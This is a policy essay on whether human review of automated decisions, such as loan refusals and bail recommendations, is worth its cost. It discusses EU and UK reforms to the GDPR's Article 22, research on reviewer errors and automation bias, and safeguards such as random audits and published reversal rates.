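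There is little other evidence, because the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many solely automated decisions they make, how many people ask for human review or how many outcomes change. Article 22 has no equivalent even to Europe's incomplete figures on content moderation. The Hamburg fine over automated credit card refusals shows that some companies were still making decisions without human involvement. None of this shows what share of decisions got meaningful review in any one year, or whether that share has changed.

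The Uber case also shows how hard it is for a problem to reach a regulator. The drivers had to suspect that software had suspended them, get data about it and find an organisation willing to complain. A refused borrower usually has less at stake, since she has lost one loan rather than her livelihood, and less to go on, since she doesn't know the other people the same software refused.

The courts' wider reading of Article 22 has changed the conduct of at least one large company, but its effect on other companies is unclear. Human review under the article may have been weak from the start in many firms, as review was at the American credit bureaus, and no figures show that it was ever better.

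### The argument over "necessary"

In November 2025, the European Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The preamble, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), lists changes that "cut administrative compliance costs" as one aim of the package, but the stated reason for changing Article 22 is legal certainty.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make them only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also wanted to let decisions qualify for the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". People would have kept the right to human intervention afterwards.

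Today, a bank that relies on the contract exception must be ready for the objection that an employee could have made the decision. It might answer that employees are too slow or that there are too many applications, and a regulator could then ask for figures. With the phrase the Commission has added, the bank wouldn't need to answer that objection. The preamble does tell companies to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective solutions, but it compares only automated solutions and no longer includes a decision by a human.

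If a strict regulator rejected the contract exception, and the lender with 30,000 refusals had neither valid consent nor a law to rely on, it would have to study every refusal before sending it. If the exception applied, it would have to review refusals only when asked, which takes 95 per cent less time. The Commission's proposal would allow this saving without mentioning the cost of a review. The proposal's actual effect would be smaller, because many lenders presumably rely on the contract exception already.

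In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) says the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22 is the one about necessity. He writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that had supported much of the Omnibus package. His wider complaint is that regulators have stretched the GDPR through their own guidance. Companies need to know whether a system is lawful before they build it, and a test based on whether a human could conceivably have made the decision is a poor guide, because a human nearly always could have.

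Another argument for the change has less to do with business. A strict ban on fully automated decisions encourages token human review. A lender that has to choose between 10,000 hours of real review and 83 hours of clicking through cases has a strong reason to choose the clicking. If it could automate openly, it would have less to gain by pretending that a person had made the decision, and applicants who asked would be entitled to have a person look at their case.

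Campaigners such as European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, oppose the proposal. EDRi (2026) objected that it moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a company that relies on one has to justify itself. Wording that starts from what companies may do could lead judges to give companies more leeway.

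Critics may worry too much about the wording "may … only where", which still forbids everything outside the exceptions. It is arguably a clearer ban than a "right", which lawyers read either as a ban or as something a person had to invoke, until the SCHUFA ruling settled the matter. The critics' objection to the added phrase about necessity is much stronger, because that phrase removes the main argument for having a person make the initial decision, and review on request can't fully replace that.

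### Where the reform stands

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, were less keen than the Commission. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, kept the reasoning about necessity in the preamble. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the structural changes to Article 22. A further draft of 21 May restored the "right not to be subject" in the article itself. According to Barczentewicz, the clarification about necessity now appeared only in the preamble, which states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it.

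A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't bind as an article does, so a court could give the passage a lot of weight or only a little. Barczentewicz concedes that this difference may matter less than the attitude of the authorities enforcing the law. He also objects that the draft makes the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, responsible for guidelines on Article 22. But the GDPR already gives the board that task, and the draft mainly corrects a cross-reference, because the exceptions have moved to a different paragraph.

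After the May draft, the member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes its main points as keeping the existing definition of personal data, allowing some sensitive data in AI training, and reducing cookie banners. Negotiations with the Commission and Parliament can begin once Parliament has its own position, which it did not have on 25 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Two parliamentary committees share the work, and one of the two lead members, Marina Kaljurand, has been openly sceptical of the package. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

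Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for justice and consumer protection, defended the package in November, saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation" or weaker protections (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). This is true of Article 22's right to human intervention after a decision, but harder to accept for the decision itself, because the Commission's text would let companies decide without a person in cases where a strict regulator would now require one.

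The EU's legislators haven't narrowed Article 22 yet. The Commission tried to, but the Council moved the most important change to a place where it would have less force. The legislators have also extended human review through the new Consumer Credit Directive.

### Britain has already changed its rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, the act allows a company to make significant decisions by software alone if it has the usual legal basis for using the data. The company no longer has to show that this is necessary for a contract or that the person agreed. Something close to the old restriction still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data.

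In every case, the company must provide safeguards by telling people about the decision and enabling them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The act sets no express cost limit on these duties. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a company shouldn't be able to avoid the duties by having someone click through each decision in ten seconds.

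| Text | May a company automate because of a contract? | Right to a human afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 today | Only if automation is necessary, which regulators read narrowly | Yes |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Yes, if the decision is necessary, even if a human could take it | Yes |
| Council draft, May 2026 | If necessary; the point about humans is in the preamble | Yes |
| UK act, 2025 | Yes, without showing necessity, unless the data is sensitive | Yes |

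The British rule greatly reduces the incentive to use a token human reviewer. Under a strict reading of the EU's rule, the lender with 30,000 refusals could save more than 9,900 hours a year by having someone click through them. In Britain it has to provide only the 500 hours of review on request, so clicking through those cases would save about 420. But the British rule also means that hardly any refusal needs human review before it goes out. Which rule produces more meaningful review depends on how many European companies now study their refusals properly. If most only click through them, Britain may have lost little meaningful review.

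The act leaves room for later cuts to human review in two ways. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could accept a lighter check without passing a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the rules, also now has a statutory duty to balance privacy against innovation and competition, as Barczentewicz notes with approval. A company that finds reviewers too expensive will probably cite this duty, although it doesn't set a cost limit on review.

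## Does human review catch enough errors to justify its cost?

Reviewers make mistakes too, which gives companies a better argument for reviewing fewer decisions than expense does. A loan officer who overturns a correct refusal may leave someone with a debt they can't repay. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, requiring review would make decisions worse on average even if it were free.

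### The case for limiting review

Reviewers are scarce, and waiting for one also does harm. Suppose the lender with 100,000 applications a year had to check all of them before replying, but could find only ten full-time reviewers. At twenty minutes an application, they would finish about 60,000 in a year and leave 40,000 people without an answer. The software would have given most of them the right answer within seconds. Someone who needed the car to get to work might lose their job while waiting.

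Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* and argues that people have no general claim to a human decision. His argument concerns decisions that governments make in large numbers and can base on plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. He doesn't think software should settle moral questions or work out what caused something.

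Huq first argues that software is often more accurate than people by the standard American courts use, which promises a process that keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision for each person. He cites an estimate that in domestic violence cases, software could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent.

A person who checks software's decisions may miss its errors and add new ones. If only people who got bad news can appeal, the new errors will all favor those who appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical example about school grades. If most objections come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, and reviewers give in, appeals will increase the number of wrong grades.

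Huq also gives two real examples. In 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and return to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. After the Supreme Court freed federal judges from a binding sentencing formula in 2005, the differences between their sentences grew sharply. Flint is the clearer example because a pipe is either defective or not, whereas differing sentences aren't necessarily wrong, as Huq acknowledges.

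Huq tentatively proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry performance standards. This would help everyone subject to the software's decisions, including people who never appeal. But a refused applicant can't see whether a system is well calibrated, so somebody else would have to check. Industry standards can also be too low, as Judge Hand found in a case about tugs, hardly any of which carried radios.

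Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. This is the hardest case for Huq, who replies that a single corrected error can mislead, because what matters is the total number of wrong decisions that people and machines make.

That total depends on how often the software is wrong, and on the reviewer's false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if

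share of reviewed decisions that are wrong × detection rate > share that are right × false-alarm rate.

The figures below are illustrative:

| Reviewed decisions that are wrong | Detection rate | Review reduces errors if the false-alarm rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% |

A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct decisions is useful when the software gets 4 per cent of cases wrong. If the software gets only 1 per cent wrong, she does more harm than good, even though her skill hasn't changed. Review on request should pass this test more easily, as with the cost test. The formula treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, the reviewer can raise three times as many false alarms before she does more harm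 than good.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The most detailed evidence that overrides can do harm comes from American bail courts, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention, but the judges were free to disagree. They jailed 12 per cent of the defendants the software would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have jailed.

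The law told the judges to release most people while keeping misconduct low, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. That gives a clear measure of success, but only for the defendants they released, which is the selective labels problem again. Angelova and colleagues got around this gap in three steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. By extending the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent, the researchers estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released.
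2. They repeated the exercise for groups of defendants below different risk scores. This gave the misconduct rate that the software would have produced on its own at each possible release rate.
3. They compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look careless merely for releasing more people.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than it would have been under the software's decisions. Since judges released 83 per cent of defendants, that comes to roughly 750 additional cases of misconduct in three and a half years. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random choice.

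The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. Their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, which the software didn't consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, reports that after these judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges' rate hardly moved.

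These results are evidence against the assumption that a person with authority to override will improve decisions. They are weaker evidence about careful review, because the judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. More time might have helped, but lack of time can't fully explain the results, because the better judges worked under the same conditions.

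Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge performs, even with about 600 cases per judge. It would therefore be hard to keep only the best tenth of the judges and make the rest follow the software. A lender with three loan officers would have even less chance of identifying its best reviewer from ordinary results.

Research on hiring and medicine is mixed on whether overriding recommendations improves outcomes. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires, and many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

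### Why reviewers agree with software

Bail judges overrode the software too readily, but reviewers can also agree with software too readily. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, 20 of which restricted "solely" automated decisions. Green compared what all 41 policies expect of reviewers with research on how people behave, and concluded that reviewers can't reliably meet those expectations.

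Green's evidence includes both kinds of failure. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants. In both cases, people had trouble telling when the software was wrong. Green argues that the usual remedies don't help much. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, and people may keep deferring to software even after being trained and explicitly told to check it.

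Green summarises other people's experiments on very different tasks, so his conclusion has no single effect size. He also reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse overrode many of their software's errors.

People don't always defer to software. In two experiments on evaluating teachers, participants given a prediction that contradicted the other evidence followed it no more when it came from software than when it came from a human expert. But whatever the source, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A reviewer with this bias may seem independent in most cases but still accept errors that match the prejudice.

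The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay.

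| Condition | Participants | What the participant had |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | The applicants' details only |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Recommendations that ignored gender and nationality |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | Recommendations that used both, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans |

Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally often, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

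The result is harder to interpret because participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and earned nothing for being fair. The generic system was also the more accurate of the two when the researchers built it, at about 91 or 92 per cent compared with 84.5. Participants who followed it may have noticed the problem but chosen to protect their earnings. Many employees face the same choice, and in follow-up interviews participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance and giving reviewers data on their own performance.

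Self-protection can have a similar effect. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases where judges received a software recommendation with cases where they didn't. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges can put some of the blame on the software if a released defendant commits a crime, an incentive that more time with the file wouldn't change.

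The order of the work may also matter. In a comparison of ways to find job candidates, human recruiters produced lists that were fairer to women and men than software did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the software's suggestions before searching for more candidates themselves. Most reviewers do no such work of their own and only approve or reject somebody else's answer.

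### Rare errors and fading skills

Two further effects could make reviewers worse at catching errors over time, even if nobody cuts their hours. The first is that people miss what they are searching for more often when it rarely appears. For example, a baggage screener who hasn't seen a knife for a month may miss the next one because they expect knives less than a screener who finds one in every tenth bag.

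Better software makes errors rarer, which could lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a lender's software improves, and the share of refusals that are wrong falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Wrong refusals fall from 40 to 10 in every 1,000. If the reviewers' detection rate also drops from 60 to 40 per cent, the number they catch falls from 24 to 4.

The reviewers have become worse at their job, but the number of wrong refusals that get past them has fallen from 16 to 6. Applicants are better off, so this wouldn't count as erosion. The danger is that the software could later start making more mistakes, for instance because a recession changes who can repay. If its error rate returned to 4 per cent and reviewers still caught only 40 per cent of the errors, they would miss 24 wrong refusals in every 1,000, compared with 16 before the software improved.

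The effect may not be as strong in reading a loan file as in scanning a picture, because reviewing a file requires reasoning as well as spotting errors. People who expect few errors may also raise fewer false alarms, which would offset part of the loss.

The second effect is loss of skill. Green notes that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and cause people's abilities to deteriorate. Gan and Gan's simulated organisation lost skill in this way because practice was no longer worthwhile. Doctors who get used to AI that points out growths during colonoscopies may also become worse at finding them unaided. The colonoscopy evidence is observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain it. It also doesn't show that a loan officer's judgement would decline at the same rate.

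Both effects can occur without a cost limit, but a limit could make them matter more, because a company could cite its reviewers' declining performance as a reason to reduce review.

### Does poor review justify less of it?

This research justifies cutting review only if reviewers would still do badly with proper time, information and training. TransUnion's clerks had six minutes for an investigation, and Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim. The Dutch civil servants needed to know why the software had flagged a family, and more reading time wouldn't have helped them. An organisation that denies reviewers what they need and then cites their poor results as a reason to cut review is relying on a problem it created.

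Sometimes the rule that reviewers have to apply is itself at fault, as with wage averaging in Michigan. Paying for more investigators there would have wasted money until the agency changed the method.

There is a good case for cutting human review where reviewers add nothing even when well resourced. An organisation could test this by giving some reviewers two minutes per file and others twenty, with the same planted errors and the same correct files. If the twenty-minute group did no better, the extra time would be wasted. If neither group caught enough errors to make up for its false alarms, the organisation could reasonably stop that kind of review and spend the money on better data or an audit. None of the experiments above made this comparison. The bail study comes closest to justifying a cut, but only for quick overrides of a tested risk score where the decision has one measurable goal.

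Even then, some kinds of review may be worth keeping. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement was indispensable in ambiguous cases. A lender could therefore stop checking clear refusals and have its loan officers review only borderline ones and those of applicants who request a review.

Green instead takes the same weaknesses as a reason for agencies to improve their software or stop using it. Governments often justify risky software by promising that a person will oversee it, and that justification fails if the person can't catch the software's errors. Huq would let well-calibrated software decide alone, while Green doubts that many of the systems governments use are good enough. They could agree about a particular system once someone had measured its errors. A company that wants to cut review because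 reviewers are bad at it should therefore have to show that its software is good enough without them.

### A hearing, reasons and someone answerable

Accuracy isn't the only reason to want a person involved. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that software isn't ready to weigh, and that software relies too much on what can be counted. They also accept that people often perform badly when they review software, so their argument supports human judgement more than human review of software. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy.

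Huq is sceptical about most of this. Someone who appears before a busy official may get a hasty, humiliating judgement from a stranger, and might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them personally. A human decision can be as hard to understand as a computed one. He suspects that the wish for a human may partly be a matter of taste that our children won't share.

Huq is probably right that the value of contact with a person varies. A five-minute video link to a judge who has already decided gives a defendant very little. But a reviewer who listens can learn facts missing from the file, such as that a debt belongs to an ex-husband, and can give reasons that respond to what the person said. People may also accept a loss more easily after being heard, though Huq notes that researchers have recently challenged the evidence that being heard makes people more likely to obey the law.

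Nominal review can't provide the benefits of a hearing and reasons, because an employee who clicks "confirm" has neither listened nor thought of a reason. If an organisation can afford only 500 hours of review, this favours giving 1,500 people twenty minutes each over giving 15,000 people two minutes each.

Answerability is less straightforward. Green warns that a duty of oversight can shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the employee who signs off its results. Public pressure may not improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

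Another argument for human involvement treats its cost as a benefit. Huq observes that each use of state power becomes cheaper when machines decide alone, so requiring a person adds friction. He thinks this is a poor basis for an individual right, because whether friction is good depends on what the state is doing. It slows benefit payments as well as debt collection. In Australia, though, this friction had limited the number of accusations until Robodebt removed it.

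## Which rules keep a cost limit from weakening review?

Other areas of law have had cost limits for decades, with very different results. British employers must protect people from harm so far as is "reasonably practicable", and courts and inspectors have kept that duty demanding since the 1940s. American employers had to accommodate a worker's religion unless doing so caused "undue hardship", but after a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, many courts excused them from any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount.

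### The mine owner's burden

The British definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case brought by the widow of a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. Timber supported only half of that stretch, although the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing the road wasn't reasonably practicable, according to a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). The Court of Appeal told owners to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", and to prove that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. An owner whose supports would have cost slightly more than they were worth would have won under Hand's barge formula, but not under this test.

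The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the test to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP is short for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE has no formula for cases in between, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. Under these rules, an employer can refuse a precaution that protects workers only if it costs more than three times its benefit. For precautions that protect the public, the limit ranges from two times the benefit for low risks to ten times for high ones.

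A multiple like this would help in the earlier lending example, where a $10 review prevented $12 of harm until the reviewers got worse and it prevented only $8. If the lender had to pay up to three times the benefit, it would have to keep providing reviews until reviewers caught fewer than 17 per cent of the wrong refusals. The drawback is that by then it would be spending $10 to prevent $3.33 of harm.

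Employers also can't lower the British standard by all doing less. HSE expects them to follow good practice, meaning standards it has recognised as satisfying the law, and they can't use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine those standards. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous sites that has since been withdrawn, treated any relaxation of controls as exceptional. It allowed one if, for example, a substance turned out to be far less toxic than people had thought. According to Ministry of Defence slides (2019), HSE also ignores an employer's size and finances when it judges the sacrifice.

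Deaths at work fell from more than 650 a year when Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974 to fewer than 200, according to SHP, a magazine for safety professionals. Many of Britain's most dangerous jobs disappeared over the same period, so the law can explain only part of the fall, but there is no sign that the cost limit weakened the duty. The limit also still had support in 2011, when *Reclaiming health*, Ragnar Löfstedt's review of the legislation for the UK government, found "no case for radically altering" it and a widespread view that its requirements were broadly right.

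Recent critics mostly complain that the gross disproportion test demands too much. In 2011 a judge on the UK's highest court called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed a test of plain proportionality instead, according to *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), which was written for a law firm that had lobbied for the change. The UK government announced in March 2026 that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in law for nuclear employers. The government objected that regulators impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit because they aim to keep the public's yearly radiation dose from a nuclear site below 1 per cent of what the average person receives from all sources.

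The American nuclear regulator plans to drop a similar rule, which requires companies to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes a radiation physicist who thinks the idea was fair but in practice forced companies to take increasingly strict precautions. A rule with a cost limit can therefore become stricter over time as well as looser.

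A fatal mine collapse is hard to hide, but a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan may never learn of the mistake. The legal test used for mine safety would therefore probably protect borrowers less well unless somebody looked for errors.

### Saturdays off

A phrase like "reasonably practicable" leaves judges to decide what employers must do. HESA Newsletter, a European trade union publication, criticised this in 2007 as a source of legal uncertainty. In the American religion cases, much of the weakening of employers' duty came from one sentence in a judgment.

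Larry Hardison worked for the airline TWA in a parts department that never closed. After a religious conversion, he stopped working on Saturdays, his Sabbath. He then moved to a building where he had too little seniority to avoid Saturday shifts, and TWA fired him. The Supreme Court ruled for TWA in 1977, mainly because the law didn't require the airline to override other workers' seniority rights. But the Court also remarked that bearing "more than a de minimis cost", or more than a trifling one, would be an undue hardship for TWA.

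The same opinion referred three times to "substantial" costs or expenditures, as the US Supreme Court pointed out in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), but many lower courts had adopted the trifling-cost standard. In 2021 an appeals court held that Walmart, which had annual profits of over $11 billion, didn't have to help a prospective assistant manager arrange voluntary shift swaps. Other courts continued to protect workers more generously. The legal standard clearly weakened, but there seem to be no figures on how many requests employers refused before and after 1977, so the evidence about practice comes from individual lawsuits and the accounts of religious groups.

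Gerald Groff, a Christian postal worker, resigned after the postal service disciplined him for refusing to work on Sundays, when it delivered parcels for Amazon. He sued, and in 2023 the Court held unanimously that to refuse a religious accommodation, an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". An employer that rules out one solution, such as making colleagues work overtime, must also consider others. The ruling only partly fixed the problem. It came after 46 years, and the Court declined to adopt the case law on disability, leaving lower courts to work out what "substantial" means in practice.

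Throughout those years, the employer had to prove hardship and the worker could sue. Neither safeguard helped much, because it is easy to prove that something costs more than a trifle. The test also compares the cost with the employer's business, while *Edwards* compares it with the risk to the worker. If courts read "commercially reasonable" as they once read "undue hardship", a $10 review would be too expensive no matter how much harm it prevented. Under the wording in *Groff*, a lender with 1,500 requests a year would have to argue that the $15,000 total was a substantial cost.

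Judges can also keep a standard from falling. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand refused to let an industry set its own duty, holding a tug owner liable for lacking radios even though hardly any tugs carried them. By that reasoning, a lender couldn't justify dismissing its reviewers merely by showing that its competitors had done the same. But Hand had evidence that an adequate radio was cheap and that a forecast would have warned the tugs of the gale. A judge deciding whether a lender should have provided human review would need similar evidence about what review costs and which errors it catches.

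### Proof, staffing and a floor for severe harm

If the deployer bears the **burden of proof**, it can't benefit from errors it never counted. A lender that has abandoned review can't then defend itself by citing how few mistakes it knows about. Colorado's draft rules put the burden on the company. Some evidence suggests that this works, since Uber lost in the Amsterdam appeal court when it couldn't show that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Hardison's case shows that the burden has little effect if the deployer has to prove only a small cost.

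Producing proof is itself expensive. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) reports complaints from nuclear companies that it is hard to know when "enough evidence is enough", and that this uncertainty can lead to overly cautious decisions and extra paperwork. For a single loan, though, this cost could be useful, because a lender will usually do a $10 review if documenting its reasons for refusing would cost several hundred dollars.

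A regulator could also **judge capacity by how many reviewers the deployer could have employed**, which would stop a company from making review unaffordable by dismissing its reviewers. In the earlier example, a review cost $10 when the lender did 6,000 a year and $15 when it did 1,000. If the lender had chosen to cut the number of reviews, it would have to use the $10 figure. HSE's withdrawn note had a similar rule for inflated costs, under which an employer's estimate counted only if it was realistic for a solution fit for purpose.

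The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the cost of a workforce that doesn't exist. Comparing a small lender with a large one might also be unfair if the small lender never had enough requests to employ a reviewer. For such a lender, the regulator could use the price of hiring an outside reviewer. It could consider a company's size, as *Groff* does, while ignoring the company's own decisions to cut staff. None of the cases in credit, benefits or content moderation tests this safeguard.

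A **floor for severe harm** requires human review of decisions such as evictions, whatever the deployer's budget. It stops managers from weighing the cost of a reviewer against the tiny cost of an automated decision, and keeps reviewers available for the cases that matter most. Colorado's presumption in favour of reviewing decisions about basic needs is weaker because a company can rebut it.

One objection to a fixed floor is that it wastes money on easy cases. Suppose a landlord makes 10,000 lease renewal decisions a year, and each wrong refusal costs the tenant $5,000. The software wrongly refuses renewal in one of every 500 cases among the 8,000 clear ones, and in one of every ten among the other 2,000. Human review costs $10 a case and catches 60 per cent of these errors.

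- Reviewing the clear cases costs $80,000 and prevents $48,000 of harm.
- Reviewing the others costs $20,000 and prevents $600,000 of harm.

The floor therefore wastes $32,000 on the clear cases. Exempting them would save that money but give the landlord a reason to call too many cases clear. If the landlord wrongly exempted about 110 of the 2,000 uncertain cases, the lost protection would cancel the saving. A sensible compromise would be to keep the floor for each kind of case until an independent audit has shown that errors there are rare. American welfare recipients have had such a floor, a hearing before their payments stop, but that doesn't show whether the hearings have remained meaningful.

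### Auditing refusals that nobody appealed

**Random audits** are probably the best value of these safeguards, because the other tests need figures that only an audit can supply. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications in a year. An independent team draws 1,000 of them at random, whether or not the applicants appealed, and finds that 40 were wrong, or 4 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is

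√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent, so the lender probably made between 2,800 and 5,200 wrong refusals. At $10 a file, this estimate costs $10,000, while checking every refusal would cost $1 million.

| Files checked | 95% interval if 4% are wrong | Cost at $10 a file |
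|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.6% to 6.4% | $2,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% to 5.2% | $10,000 |
| 4,000 | 3.4% to 4.6% | $40,000 |
| All 100,000 | No sampling error | $1,000,000 |

The precision depends almost entirely on how many files the team checks. If the lender grew to a million refusals a year, checking 1,000 files would still cost $10,000 and give nearly the same interval. The audit would then cost one cent per refusal instead of ten. The cost of full review rises with the number of decisions, so a growing company has a much weaker excuse for dropping an audit than for dropping full review.

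The rule should fix the size of the audit sample in advance. An audit that happens to find few errors looks like a waste of money. If a lender could stop auditing after one such year, it might never learn that the result was due to chance, a problem known as Denrell's hot stove effect.

A sample of 1,000 files would often miss a rise in the error rate from 4 to 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change, the team would need to check about 6,700 files in each of the two years, at $67,000 a year. If a minority group made up 5 per cent of the sample, the team would check only 50 of its files and expect to find two errors, so it would need to draw extra files from that group.

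The interval also relies on the auditors making no mistakes. If they caught only 60 per cent of the wrong refusals and raised no false alarms, they would report an error rate of about 2.4 per cent, with an interval that didn't include the true 4 per cent. Having two people read each file would help but could double the cost. An auditor can discover that an applicant had already paid off a debt, but nobody can tell from the file whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

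Michigan's recheck of its fraud findings is the best evidence that reviewing unappealed decisions catches errors, since the state reversed about 70 per cent of the findings. But it was a complete recheck after a scandal, not a routine sample, so it doesn't show that regular audits would have kept investigators in place. The first audits under the EU's content moderation law also suggest that auditors' independence matters, because the platforms being audited supplied some of the benchmarks.

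### Published figures and minimum times

A duty to **publish review and reversal rates** costs less than an audit, because a company that keeps proper records already has most of the figures. Publication lets people see a standard falling before the lower standard becomes normal across an industry, and it may attract a regulator's attention. ProPublica used public complaint data to find that Experian's relief rate had dropped below 1 per cent. But the rate dropped even though the data was public, so publication alone does not prevent a decline.

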